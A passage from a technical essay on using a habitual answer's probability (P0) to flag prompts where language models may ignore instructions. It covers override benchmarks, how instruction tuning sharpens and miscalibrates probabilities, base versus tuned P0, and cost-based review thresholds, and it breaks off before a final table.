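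Failure rates for sentiment and arithmetic also fell as model size increased, with one exception. On MultiArith, a set of 180 word problems, the 27B model returned the ordinary answer more often than the 9B model, even though it solved 97% of the problems under the ordinary instruction. Comparison with the smallest model is not very informative on this test, because that model could solve only about 16 of the problems.

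Each result is an average over three wordings of the instruction. The wording made the most difference at 4B and 9B, where the models were switching from ignoring the instruction to following it. The contest model predicts this, because a small change in the instruction's push can alter the answer only when the push roughly equals the familiar answer's lead.

Comparing the sizes also shows that a developer can't use P0 to choose the more obedient of two assistants. On MAWPS, another set of word problems, accuracy under the ordinary instruction rose from 27% in the smallest model to 94% in the largest. The largest model presumably gives the correct answer a much higher probability, so its average P0 should be higher too, yet it overrode instructions far less often. A higher P0 may well mean a higher risk of overriding within one model, but the relation can run the other way between models.

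Farajidizaji and Raina did not compare P0 with the failures, although they had nearly everything they needed to do so for two of their three tasks, multiple choice and sentiment. On those tasks, their program read the model's scores for the permitted answers and chose the answer with the highest score. Saving the correct answer's probability under the ordinary instruction would have given them a P0 for every question to compare with the override under the reversed instruction.

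### Rules that oppose a default

Larger and newer models rarely fail such simple requests, but they also receive instructions that are harder to keep track of. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tuned models as coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands over many steps. Each of the 60 tasks had 25 to 35 rules, such as not leaving generated cache files behind. The rules were spread across several sources, including the system prompt, project files and tool descriptions.

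An agent that obeys a rule might have done the same without it. To check, Huang and colleagues ran nine models on tasks with the rule left out and recorded whether the agents broke it. They labeled a rule if at least five of the nine models agreed. This produced labels for 287 of the 642 rules in their library, and the other labels came from earlier human curation or have no traceable origin.

All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed a default than on all rules combined, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. This comparison understates the difference, because just over half of the verdicts in the combined figure concerned rules that opposed a default. When those are excluded from the combined figure, the gap is about 12 points.

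Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, defined the default more precisely, for each model and question. They asked each model the question without formatting rules and noted the features of its answer, such as bullet points or headings. A rule against bullet points opposes the default if the model used them for that question, and agrees with it otherwise. The same rule can oppose one model's default and match another's.

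They compared the two kinds of rule directly in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, giving it three formatting rules either one at a time or all together.

| Test | Rules that oppose the default | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, average of 12 models | 72% followed | 84% followed |
| Gao and colleagues, one rule at a time | 86.8% followed | 91.3% followed |
| Gao and colleagues, three rules together | 84.1% followed | 87.3% followed |

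The 84% figure was calculated from the published totals. The "other" rules in that row include neutral ones, while in the remaining two rows all of them agree with the default.

Both studies relied on language models to judge most of the results. In *Harness-IF*, GPT-5.2 was involved in about 87% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample again, the two models agreed on only 62% of the verdicts they could compare, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The direction of the gap looks more reliable, because verdicts from automatic checks alone, such as pattern matching, still showed a 13-point gap between all rules and those that opposed a default, although these checks cover a different mix of rules.

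A model can also break a rule without following its habit. If it normally writes without headings and the rule asks for three, writing two breaks the rule but also departs from the habit. Qwen3.6-27B broke about 9% of the rules that agreed with its default when it received them one at a time, and habit can't explain those failures. The difference between the two columns is therefore a better guide to the effect of habit than the failure rate alone. Even that difference may partly reflect how demanding the rules are, since a rule that requires extra work is more likely both to oppose a default and to be broken.

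### How often newer models fail

These results make it hard to give a single override rate for current models. On reversed multiple-choice questions, the rate for a 27B model was at most about 4%. In *Harness-IF*, the best model on opposing rules, Claude Opus 4.7, broke 21% of them, and the worst broke 34%. The agents had far more to keep track of, and most failures across all rules were failures to do something a rule required, some of which may be plain forgetting.

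Gao and colleagues tested ten models with a stricter measure. They count a rule that opposes the default as followed only if the model obeys it in every instruction that contains it, and the rule must appear in at least two. Kimi K3 followed 80% of these rules, GPT-5.6 Sol 79%, Claude Opus 4.6 64% and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking 55%. They had removed the easiest instructions from the test, so ordinary prompts would give higher rates.

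Model size and task difficulty thus change the rate greatly, so a flag that is useful for one assistant may have very few ignored instructions to detect in another.

### What a yes-or-no default can show

Both benchmarks support the premise that instructions are harder to follow when they go against a habit, but they can't show that stronger habits are harder to break. A model that uses bullet points in 60% of its answers to a question and one that uses them in 99% will usually get the same label, although P0 would clearly separate them. Nearly every prompt a developer would want to screen goes against some habit, so nearly all of them would get the same label.

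Whether a rule opposes a default is, by itself, a weak predictor of whether a model will break it. If a developer scored every rule that opposes a default as 1 and the rest as 0, the AUROC for predicting a broken rule would be about 0.59 in *Harness-IF* and 0.56 for Gao's separately tested rules, calculated from the published totals. The comparable AUROC for P0 in Rana's data was about 0.76, though for a different model and a much simpler task.

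Errors in the labels probably make the effect of opposing a habit look weaker than it is. Gao and colleagues treat a single answer from the model as its default, and acknowledge that this doesn't show how often the model uses that format. If a model uses bullet points in 40% of its answers, the label depends on which answer they happened to get. Huang's labels come from a vote among nine models, only five of which are among the 12 tested. A rule may therefore oppose the majority's habit but match the habit of the model being tested.

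Researchers could easily turn either label into a probability. Gao and colleagues could ask each question 20 times and record the share of answers with bullet points. Huang and colleagues already have up to nine results for many rules, and a rule that all nine models broke by default presumably opposes a stronger habit than one that only five broke. Comparing failure rates between these groups of rules would be a crude test of whether habit strength matters, but a better one than any of these benchmarks now provides.

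All of these defaults come from tuned models, and some may not exist in the base model. Gao and colleagues describe another benchmark that focuses on such cases, *Inverse IFEval* by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025). It has eight categories of counterintuitive instructions, and its formatting tasks reverse conventions associated with post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. If a model learned to use bullet points only in those stages, its base model might give them a low P0, and a flag based on P0 would miss the habit.

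## What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Rana measured P0 on the same tuned model that then received the instruction. A base model's P0 comes from the model before instruction tuning, so it can be a warning sign of overrides only if tuning roughly preserves the order of the relevant probabilities. Tuning changes many of these probabilities, by different amounts for different prompts.

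### The loss of calibration

The first signs of this came from studies of calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that base models were well calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) then reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference alignment, made calibration worse. Few developers seem to have published such figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer evidence therefore comes from models with published weights.

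In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D and ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain-text prompt and once with its own chat format.

The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of predictions grouped by confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2.

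| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the average error from 0.06 to 0.19, and adding the chat format raised it to 0.22. Tuning alone also raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The chat format accounts for only about a sixth of the total increase in error, so it is probably not the main reason a base model's P0 differs from a tuned model's.

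Base models are not always calibrated either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found them well calibrated, even below 1 billion parameters, when they answered directly and answers with the same meaning were counted as one, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report calibration errors of 0.68 to 0.75 for answer probabilities on a set of maths problems, apparently in base models. Those models wrote out a solution first, after which they may give the answer a probability near 1 whether or not the working is right. These problems matter little for a one-word answer such as "Paris", but they would matter for a P0 measured after a chain of reasoning.

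Rescaling could repair a calibration error that came only from a change of scale. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that tuning was also associated with a weaker ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They took 12 answers to each question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and used how much the answers varied in meaning to predict whether the model was right. The AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 0.778 and 0.681 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

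Spreading the 12 answers over six paraphrases of the question closed about half of this gap but hardly changed the base model's scores. This suggests that a single wording is less reliable for a tuned model than for a base model, which is an extra reason to average P0 over several wordings when measuring it on a tuned model.

All of these studies judge probabilities by whether the answer is true, but P0 is meant to measure how likely a model is to give the answer. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, the base model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and the tuned model gives it 0.90. The capital is Canberra, so 0.90 is the worse estimate of whether "Sydney" is correct. But it is exactly how often the assistant will say "Sydney", because the assistant draws its answers from the tuned model's distribution. The tuned model's P0 can therefore be poorly calibrated and still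 measure what the assistant will say, but the poor calibration is a reason to distrust the base model's P0, since it shows that tuning has changed the probabilities.

### How far tuned models settle on one answer

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this kind of change more directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked base and tuned models to draw answers at random from a stated distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and compared 200 draws with the target.

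Their measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and a model always answers A, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. This distance is also the most that the two distributions can differ in the probability of any answer or group of answers, so it limits how far apart two values of P0 can be.

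Averaged over five targets, the distance was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the tuned version. It rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. The increases are 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 (the second is not 0.25 because of rounding). Both distances are measured from the same targets, so the base and tuned versions of each model must differ from each other by at least these amounts on average.

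The tuned Qwen model is an extreme example. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 5, it had a distance of 0.80, the same as a model that gives one number every time. The base model's distance was 0.18, which means it gave no number more than 38% of the time. If an instruction then ruled out the tuned model's most common answer, P0 would be about 1 for the tuned model and at most about 0.38 for the base model.

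Two further tests suggest that instruction tuning, rather than additional training in general, causes this. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base but was trained on trillions more tokens without instructions, and its average distance was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's. Jang and colleagues also subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version and added a growing share of the difference back to the base. The probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo 2, a fully open model family, and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

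The effect varied across tasks, though. The tuned Llama model was much closer to the 70/30 target than its base (0.02 against 0.15). These tasks also have no right answer, so tuning can easily make a model favour one option. When asked for the capital of France, both versions of a model will usually put nearly all their probability on "Paris", so the base P0 should be a much better guide to the tuned model's probability.

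### Why sharpening can change the order of prompts

These results look like sharpening, in which probable answers gain probability at the expense of improbable ones. A simple version raises every probability to a power k and divides by the total so that they again add up to 1:

new probability = p^k / (sum of p^k over all answers)

With k = 5, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, a common setting for making outputs less random. The table below shows two invented prompts, with the base model's probabilities in the middle columns.

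| Prompt | Forbidden answer | Base P0 | Other answers | P0 after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a dog breed | Poodle | 0.40 | 60 breeds at 0.01 each | almost 1 |
| Tea or coffee? | tea | 0.45 | coffee at 0.55 | 0.27 |

The base P0 is higher for "tea" (0.45) than for "Poodle" (0.40), but sharpening reverses the order. Raising each probability to the fifth power and renormalizing brings "Poodle" close to 1, because its 60 alternatives have a probability of only 0.01 each (0.40^5 = 0.01024 against 60 × 0.01^5 = 0.000000006). "Tea" falls to 0.27, because its single alternative starts at 0.55 (0.45^5 = 0.0185 against 0.55^5 = 0.0503, and 0.0185 / (0.0185 + 0.0503) = 0.27).

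Sharpening multiplies the log-probability gap between any two answers by k. The lead of "poodle" over each of its rivals grows from 3.7 nats to 18.4, while the gap by which "tea" trails "coffee" grows from 0.2 to 1.0. The outcome therefore depends on how P0 compares with the probabilities of the strongest rivals. Whether the remaining 0.60 belongs to one rival or is spread over sixty can't be determined from P0 alone.

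Recalibrating the base P0 can't fix this, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves "tea" above "Poodle". Someone with the base model's whole distribution could apply the sharpening formula directly, but would first have to estimate k. A simpler precaution is to record the probability of the most likely alternative answer along with P0.

Reversals can also happen between very predictable answers, where they are hard to see in plain probabilities. Suppose one familiar answer has a base P0 of 0.92 and a single rival at 0.08, and another has a P0 of 0.90 and ten rivals at 0.01 each. After sharpening with k = 5, both familiar answers exceed 0.9999, but their log-odds are 12.2 and 20.2. If an instruction then lowered the log-odds by 15, the familiar answer would override the instruction 6% of the time for the first prompt and 99% for the second.

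Real tuning is more complicated than raising probabilities to a single power, but on multiple-choice questions a single power seems to explain much of the change. Luo and colleagues (2025) developed a method that fits one temperature to bring a tuned model's probabilities back in line with its base model's. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method lowered the calibration error on MMLU from 0.26 to 0.07 for the tuned Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.25 to 0.06 for OLMo 2 7B. This would be expected if tuning sharpened the probabilities of the four options by about the same amount on most questions, although the average error can also be small because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

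### Where base and tuned models agree

Instruction tuning leaves most token choices unchanged. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) checked how the base model ranked each token in answers written by tuned models. About 78% of the tokens were the base model's top choice, and about 92% were among its top three. The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers.

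Agreement also depends on how confident the base model is. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B on maths word problems. Where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model's top token was different more than 90% of the time. The base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the chat model's top token was not among the base model's top three.

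This suggests that when a base model strongly favours a word, the tuned model usually favours it too. A high base P0 would then rarely indicate a habit that the tuned model lacks.

But the percentages probably overstate the agreement on the tokens that matter here, because they also count easy tokens, such as the later ones in "Ouagadougou". Lin and colleagues found that tuning matters more for the earlier tokens of an answer, and the familiar word usually comes early in a short answer. Two models can also have the same top choice but give it very different probabilities, such as 0.40 and 0.90 for "Sydney".

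The kind of tuning also affects how much the probabilities change. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared supervised tuning, in which a model imitates written answers, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores the model's own attempts. Both improved reasoning, but GRPO changed the base model's token choices much less. Jang and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 2. The distance from the target grew by 0.085 with supervised tuning, 0.090 with preference alignment, and only 0.031 in the final stage, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A base P0 may therefore describe some assistants much better than others.

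### Habits that tuning creates

The positions where the models disagree are a problem for the base P0 if they include habits that an unusual instruction forbids, such as polite openings. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a tuned Llama 2 model starts its answer to a maths problem with "Sure", while the base model goes straight to an answer. If a company tells its assistant to leave out pleasantries, the familiar answer is "Sure". The tuned model might give "Sure" a P0 of 0.80 and the base model 0.01. With those values, the base P0 would rank one of the riskiest prompts among the safest.

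The same goes for the bullet points discussed earlier, and for correcting the user. Suppose a teacher asks an assistant to repeat a pupil's sentence for an exercise, with its spelling mistakes left in. An assistant trained on well-edited responses may fix the mistakes anyway. A base model has been trained on plenty of text that repeats errors exactly, so it may give the corrected spelling a low probability.

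Instruction tuning normally counts only the model's errors on the response, not the prompt, so the model can easily learn habits that don't depend on the prompt. If thousands of responses start with "Sure", the model can reduce its error by raising the probability of "Sure" after every prompt, without using anything in the prompt.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, suspect that this encourages models to memorise patterns in the responses. They trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response errors. The standard setting, which ignores prompt errors, did not give the best average performance in any of 15 combinations of model and training data. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the best settings gave prompts and responses about equal weight on average (0.48 and 0.43). These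 results fit their explanation, though they did not directly measure habits such as polite openings.

Tuning can also create a familiar answer to a puzzle. Fei and colleagues used a test that describes a coin that some people turn over and others leave alone, then asks which side ends up on top. The answer follows from counting how many times the coin is turned over, but the large tuned models tended to say the chance was 50%, the usual answer to questions about coin tosses. The tuned Llama 2 70B got 38% of these questions right, and the tuned Gemma 2 27B got 11%.

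Fei and colleagues then had the base models write the answers, with a much smaller tuned model supplying roughly one token in ten. Accuracy rose to 57% with Llama and 43% with Gemma. The 50% habit therefore seems to come largely from tuning the large models, and a P0 from their base models might well not have revealed it.

### Whether tuning strengthens old meanings

Tuning could also make existing habits harder to override. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this by showing models examples with swapped labels, so that positive reviews, for instance, were labeled "negative", and then asking for the label of a new item. Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models were worse at adopting the swapped labels than the PaLM base models. But they were better at learning labels with no prior meaning, so they had not become worse at learning from examples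 in general.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that this depends on the training data. Symbol tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary ones, so the model has to work out from the examples what each label stands for. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. The symbol-tuned models did much better than chance on three of the datasets, while the ordinary instruction-tuned models did not do so on any.

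Small models still have trouble with this task. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. His measure of success required correct answers under the flipped meanings, and the success rate was exactly zero.

With flipped examples, unlike the instructions discussed so far, the model has to infer that it should reverse the labels, and it may reasonably take the examples for mistakes. When Farajidizaji and Raina explicitly asked for the reverse, their largest tuned model nearly always complied on multiple-choice questions. Tuning may well strengthen both a label's old meaning and the effect of an explicit instruction, in which case how the request is made would determine which has more influence. Either way, two assistants tuned from the same base model can differ in how strongly they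 favor the old labels, and P0 can't show this difference because it is measured on the base model they share.

### The case for the base model

There are still good reasons to think that a base model's probabilities contain useful information about the assistant. One is that a base model needs little training to follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on responses alone, without the instructions that had prompted them. The resulting models beat ordinarily tuned models in over 40% of comparisons, while untuned base models won fewer than 10%. Even training on a single task, such as writing poems or recipes, produced models that followed other kinds of instructions.

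They then tried a method that needs no training, multiplying the base model's probabilities by those of a tiny program with three rules. The program gradually makes the answer more likely to end, lowers the scores of a few fixed words and symbols, and makes words already used in the answer less likely. The combination won about 24% of comparisons with a version of Llama 2 7B tuned on 1,000 examples.

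If tuning worked like this, the base P0 would be an excellent guide. For two words w and v:

new P(w) / new P(v) = [base P(w) / base P(v)] × [rules P(w) / rules P(v)]

Where the rules treat both words the same, the last ratio is 1, and w keeps the lead over v that it had in the base model. For example, "Paris" would lead "Lyon" by as much as before. But Hewitt doubts that models actually learn this during tuning, and the sharpening that Jang and colleagues measured would change such leads. The result shows that a modest change is enough to produce an assistant, but developers may make larger changes.

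BaseCal, the method of Tan and colleagues, comes closest to using a base P0 in practice. The tuned model answers a question, and the base model then assigns a probability to each token of that answer, given the question. The average of these probabilities is the confidence score. One would measure a base P0 for the tuned model's habitual answer the same way, except for the averaging.

Tan and colleagues tested it on tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B, using MMLU and four free-form question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD. On average, the calibration error was 56% lower than with the tuned models' own probabilities and 43% lower than with the best alternatives that don't need labelled answers. On TriviaQA, the error fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen. Some errors remained large, such as 0.30 for Llama on SQuAD.

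A second version trains a linear map from the tuned model's last internal state to the base model's, then applies the base model's output step, so the base model doesn't have to be run for each answer. Its average error was 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the full method. The success of such a simple map suggests that the tuned model still contains much of the information behind the base model's probabilities.

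However, BaseCal predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether a familiar answer will override an instruction. If the base model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and the tuned model gives it 0.90, BaseCal helps by lowering the confidence in a wrong answer. But if a user has forbidden the word "Sydney", the lower number could understate the tuned model's tendency to say it. These experiments did not measure what the models did when told to avoid their usual answer.

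These results also provide little evidence that the base model ranks answers better. On TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues compared BaseCal with a single temperature fitted to the tuned model using labelled answers. The Brier scores, which average the squared gap between confidence and outcome, differed by less than 0.01 for all three models. BaseCal did better on MMLU, and the fitted temperature did better on Natural Questions. Someone who already has a good set of labelled answers may therefore gain little from adding the base model.

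Miao and Ungar found another sign that tuning leaves parts of the base model intact. They recorded a base model's internal activations when it stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence, and took the difference as a direction. Adding or subtracting this direction in the tuned model changed the confidence it stated. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, average stated confidence was 88% without intervention, 11% with the strongest subtraction and 96% with the strongest addition. The directions also worked in Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

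That is good evidence of a shared internal structure, but stated confidence is not a token probability. Miao and Ungar found that in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the direction for stated confidence was almost unrelated to the direction that tracked accuracy. A representation of confidence can therefore persist through tuning even if the probability of "Paris" or "Poodle" changes.

### Choosing between base P0 and tuned P0

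| | Base P0 | Tuned P0 |
|---|---|---|
| What it reflects | Habits from the pretraining text | The assistant's current habits, whatever their origin |
| What it misses | Sharpening, habits from tuning, differences between assistants | Whether a habit comes from pretraining or tuning |
| What it requires | The base model's weights and a prompt that suits text completion | The assistant's token probabilities, or many sampled answers |
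| When to measure it again | When the base model changes | After every change to the assistant |

The tuned P0 is the better first choice for predicting what a particular assistant will do. It already includes the effects of sharpening and tuned habits, and Rana's results at least show that it can rank prompts better than chance. The base P0 comes from a model further removed from the assistant, and the evidence so far gives no clear reason to expect an advantage that makes up for this. In Zhang and colleagues' counting experiment, a short round of training removed the link between a model's prior and its errors, which is a reason to expect the base P0 to predict worse in some cases.

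Base P0 and tuned P0 take about the same compute, but for a closed assistant, only the developer can measure both. A developer with many assistants built on one base could use a single set of base P0 values as a rough first screen, then compute tuned P0 only for the prompts each assistant will face.

Measuring P0 in both the base and tuned models may be more useful than choosing one. If "Sure" has a tuned P0 of 0.80 and a base P0 of 0.01, the habit almost certainly comes from tuning, and the developer could weaken it by changing the training responses. If "Paris" has a P0 near 1 in both models, the habit comes from pretraining, and examples in which the assistant avoids the obvious answer might help more. Only the base P0 is available before tuning begins, so a developer could use it to decide which familiar answers those examples should cover.

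## Choosing a threshold

To use P0 as a flag, a developer has to choose the value above which to review a prompt. The calculations below use the results of Rana's forbidden-word study, so they apply to tuned P0. Nobody appears to have published the data needed to repeat them for base P0.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that end in an override, and recall is the share of overrides that are flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of prompts that don't end in an override but are flagged anyway, out of all prompts that don't end in an override.

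A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee high precision. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts end in an override, and a threshold flags all 10 along with 50 prompts where the model complies. The false-alarm rate is 50/990, or about 5%, but precision is 10/60, or about 17%.

Rana doesn't report these rates, but we can calculate them from the five bins. A threshold of 0.8 flags the 903 prompts in the top bin, where the override rate is 43.9%. If the model answers each prompt once, that is about 396 of the 567 overrides in the whole set of 2,500 prompts.

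precision = 396 / 903 = 44%

recall = 396 / 567 = 70%

false-alarm rate = (903 − 396) / (2,500 − 567) = 26%

The table repeats this arithmetic for the other bin edges.

| Flag when P0 is at least | Prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 903 | 44% | 70% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 1,185 | 39% | 81% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 1,331 | 37% | 86% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 1,496 | 34% | 90% | 51% |
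| 0 (everything) | 2,500 | 23% | 100% | 100% |

Greedy answers give results close to those for sampled answers. The greedy answers include 624 overrides, of which 438 came from the top bin and 62 from the 1,004 prompts with a P0 below 0.2. At a threshold of 0.8, precision is 49%, recall is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 25%; at 0.2, the figures are 38%, 90% and 50%.

Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the AUROC. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.76, the figure reported earlier.

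The area under the curve summarises all thresholds, so it can't be used to choose one. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 flags 593 more prompts and catches about 116 more overrides, so about 20% of the extra flags are correct. That is slightly worse than picking prompts at random from the whole set, where 23% end in an override. Whether the extra flags are worthwhile depends on how much effort each check takes.

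### Weighing checks against missed overrides

Suppose a check costs C, a missed override costs M, and a check always catches an override. If a prompt has a probability p of ending in an override, leaving it unchecked costs p × M on average. Checking is cheaper when p × M is greater than C, so the rule is:

flag when p > C / M

If a review costs $1 and a missed override costs $10, a prompt is worth checking when its risk of an override is above 10%. If reviewers catch only 80% of the overrides they look at, each check prevents less damage, so the threshold rises to 12.5%.

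The p in this rule is the risk of an override, which is not the same as P0. Rana's fitted curve converts one into the other. Writing r for C / M and solving the curve for P0 gives:

threshold = (2.95 + ln(r / (1 − r))) / 2.76

| Cost of a check ÷ cost of a miss | Flag when P0 is above |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 (nearly everything) |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | never |

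A prompt is worth checking when its fitted risk is higher than the burden of a check divided by the harm of a miss. The fitted risk is about 5% when P0 is 0 and peaks at about 45% when P0 is 1, so P0 can only help with the decision when this ratio is between those two values. If the ratio is lower, every prompt is worth checking, and if it is higher, as when a check is half as bad as a miss, no prompt is.

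The thresholds are not reliable to two decimal places. The observed override rate is almost flat between 0.4 and 0.8, whereas the curve climbs steadily. For a ratio of 0.2, any threshold in that range therefore works about equally well.

Adding up the costs directly from the bins avoids relying on the curve. The table below shows the results for 1,000 prompts with the same mix as Rana's, assuming a missed override costs $10.

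| Cost of a check | Check nothing | Flag P0 ≥ 0.8 | Flag P0 ≥ 0.2 | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2,270 | $1,040 | $820 | $1,000 |
| $2 | $2,270 | $1,400 | $1,410 | $2,000 |
| $5 | $2,270 | $2,490 | $3,210 | $5,000 |

If each check costs $1, flagging at 0.8 costs slightly more than checking everything, because the 30% of overrides it misses are expensive. If each check costs $5, checking nothing is cheapest.

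Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, derive an equivalent rule for a model that can decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), where t is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more cautious users. On average, answering scores at least as well as declining if the probability of being right is at least t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Declining therefore scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a mistake scores 10 less, so the model should decline when the risk of error is above 0.1.

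Their measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, averages the points over all values of t. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error (68% and 69%) and ranking score. But Llama's Behavioral Alignment Score was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers came with a stated confidence near 100%. Two signals can therefore look equally good by the usual measures and lead to very different losses. A developer who knows the costs should compare thresholds by total cost, as in the table above.

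If a reviewer has time to check only 50 prompts a day, the developer can sort the day's prompts by P0 and send the 50 with the highest values. P0 then has to rank prompts well but doesn't have to be calibrated. However, this method doesn't show whether the 50 checks are worth the reviewer's time.

*How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) describes a way to choose the threshold for a system that looks up documents when a model's first token is uncertain. The paper plots the share of errors caught against the share of questions that trigger a lookup, then picks a point where further lookups bring little benefit. In its data, the gains were steep until the system caught about 85% of errors. In Rana's data, the gains slow sooner, since 36% of prompts account for 70% of overrides and the next 24% add only 20 points.

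### When the mix of prompts changes

All these figures depend on how many prompts fall in each bin. Rana chose prompts to cover the full range of P0, and real users may send a very different mix.

Suppose 95% of a company's prompts fall in the lowest bin and 5% in the highest, with the same override rate in each bin as before. Out of 1,000 prompts, the 950 in the lowest bin lead to about 51 overrides and the 50 in the highest lead to about 22. With a threshold of 0.8, precision is still 44%, but recall is only 22/73, or 30%, so a developer who chose 0.8 to catch 70% of overrides would miss most of them.

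The area under the curve also falls, from 0.76 to about 0.63, even though the model in this example hasn't changed. Most of the overrides now come from prompts that each carry a low risk, so catching them means also flagging many compliant prompts.

The cost rule still works, because it depends only on the risk at each level of P0. If a prompt with a P0 of 0.9 was worth checking before, it still is. This is a good reason to set the threshold by costs rather than by a target recall, unless an outside requirement fixes the recall.

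The false-alarm rate drops to 3% in this mix, but even a low rate can produce a lot of work when overrides are rare. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of thresholds for language models used as classifiers, gives the example of an email filter whose 1% false-alarm rate sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts.

### When the model changes

The risk at a given P0 can differ between models. Suppose a better assistant has one tenth the odds of an override at every P0. At a P0 of 1, the fitted odds would fall from 0.83 to 0.083, and the risk would fall from 45% to about 8%. More than nine out of ten flags would then be false alarms, even for the most predictable answers.

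Applying the same reduction to Rana's five bins lowers the precision at a threshold of 0.8 from 44% to about 7%. Recall rises from 70% to 77%, so a developer who tracked only recall would not notice the problem. If a miss is ten times as bad as a check, no prompt is worth flagging any more, but the old threshold of 0.27 would still flag more than half of Rana's prompts.

A tenfold reduction is plausible, since Farajidizaji and Raina found a much larger difference on reversed multiple-choice questions between the smallest and largest models they tested. In this invented example, the order of the prompts stays the same, so changing the curve's constant from −2.95 to −5.25 would correct the curve. A real change of model could also alter the slope and the order.

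A threshold chosen for a tuned model can't simply be reused on its base model, because sharpening can change how the prompts rank by P0. In the "Poodle" and "tea" example, a threshold of 0.8 on the tuned model flags only "Poodle". No threshold on the base model's P0 can flag "Poodle" alone, because "tea" has the higher P0 there.

Raw log-probabilities add further problems. A cut-off of −0.22 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.8, but only if both models' scores cover the same spellings and treat multi-token answers the same way. With the token probabilities assumed earlier, "Ouagadougou" falls below this cut-off when those probabilities are multiplied together, but above it after length normalisation. Length normalisation could also give the word a different score in a model that splits it into fewer tokens, even if that model wrote the word just as often.

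Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds carry over between sets of questions. For each of 19 scores meant to detect wrong answers, they used 500 labelled questions to find the threshold for a target recall, then applied it to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between target and actual recall for the length-normalised log-probability of the answer.

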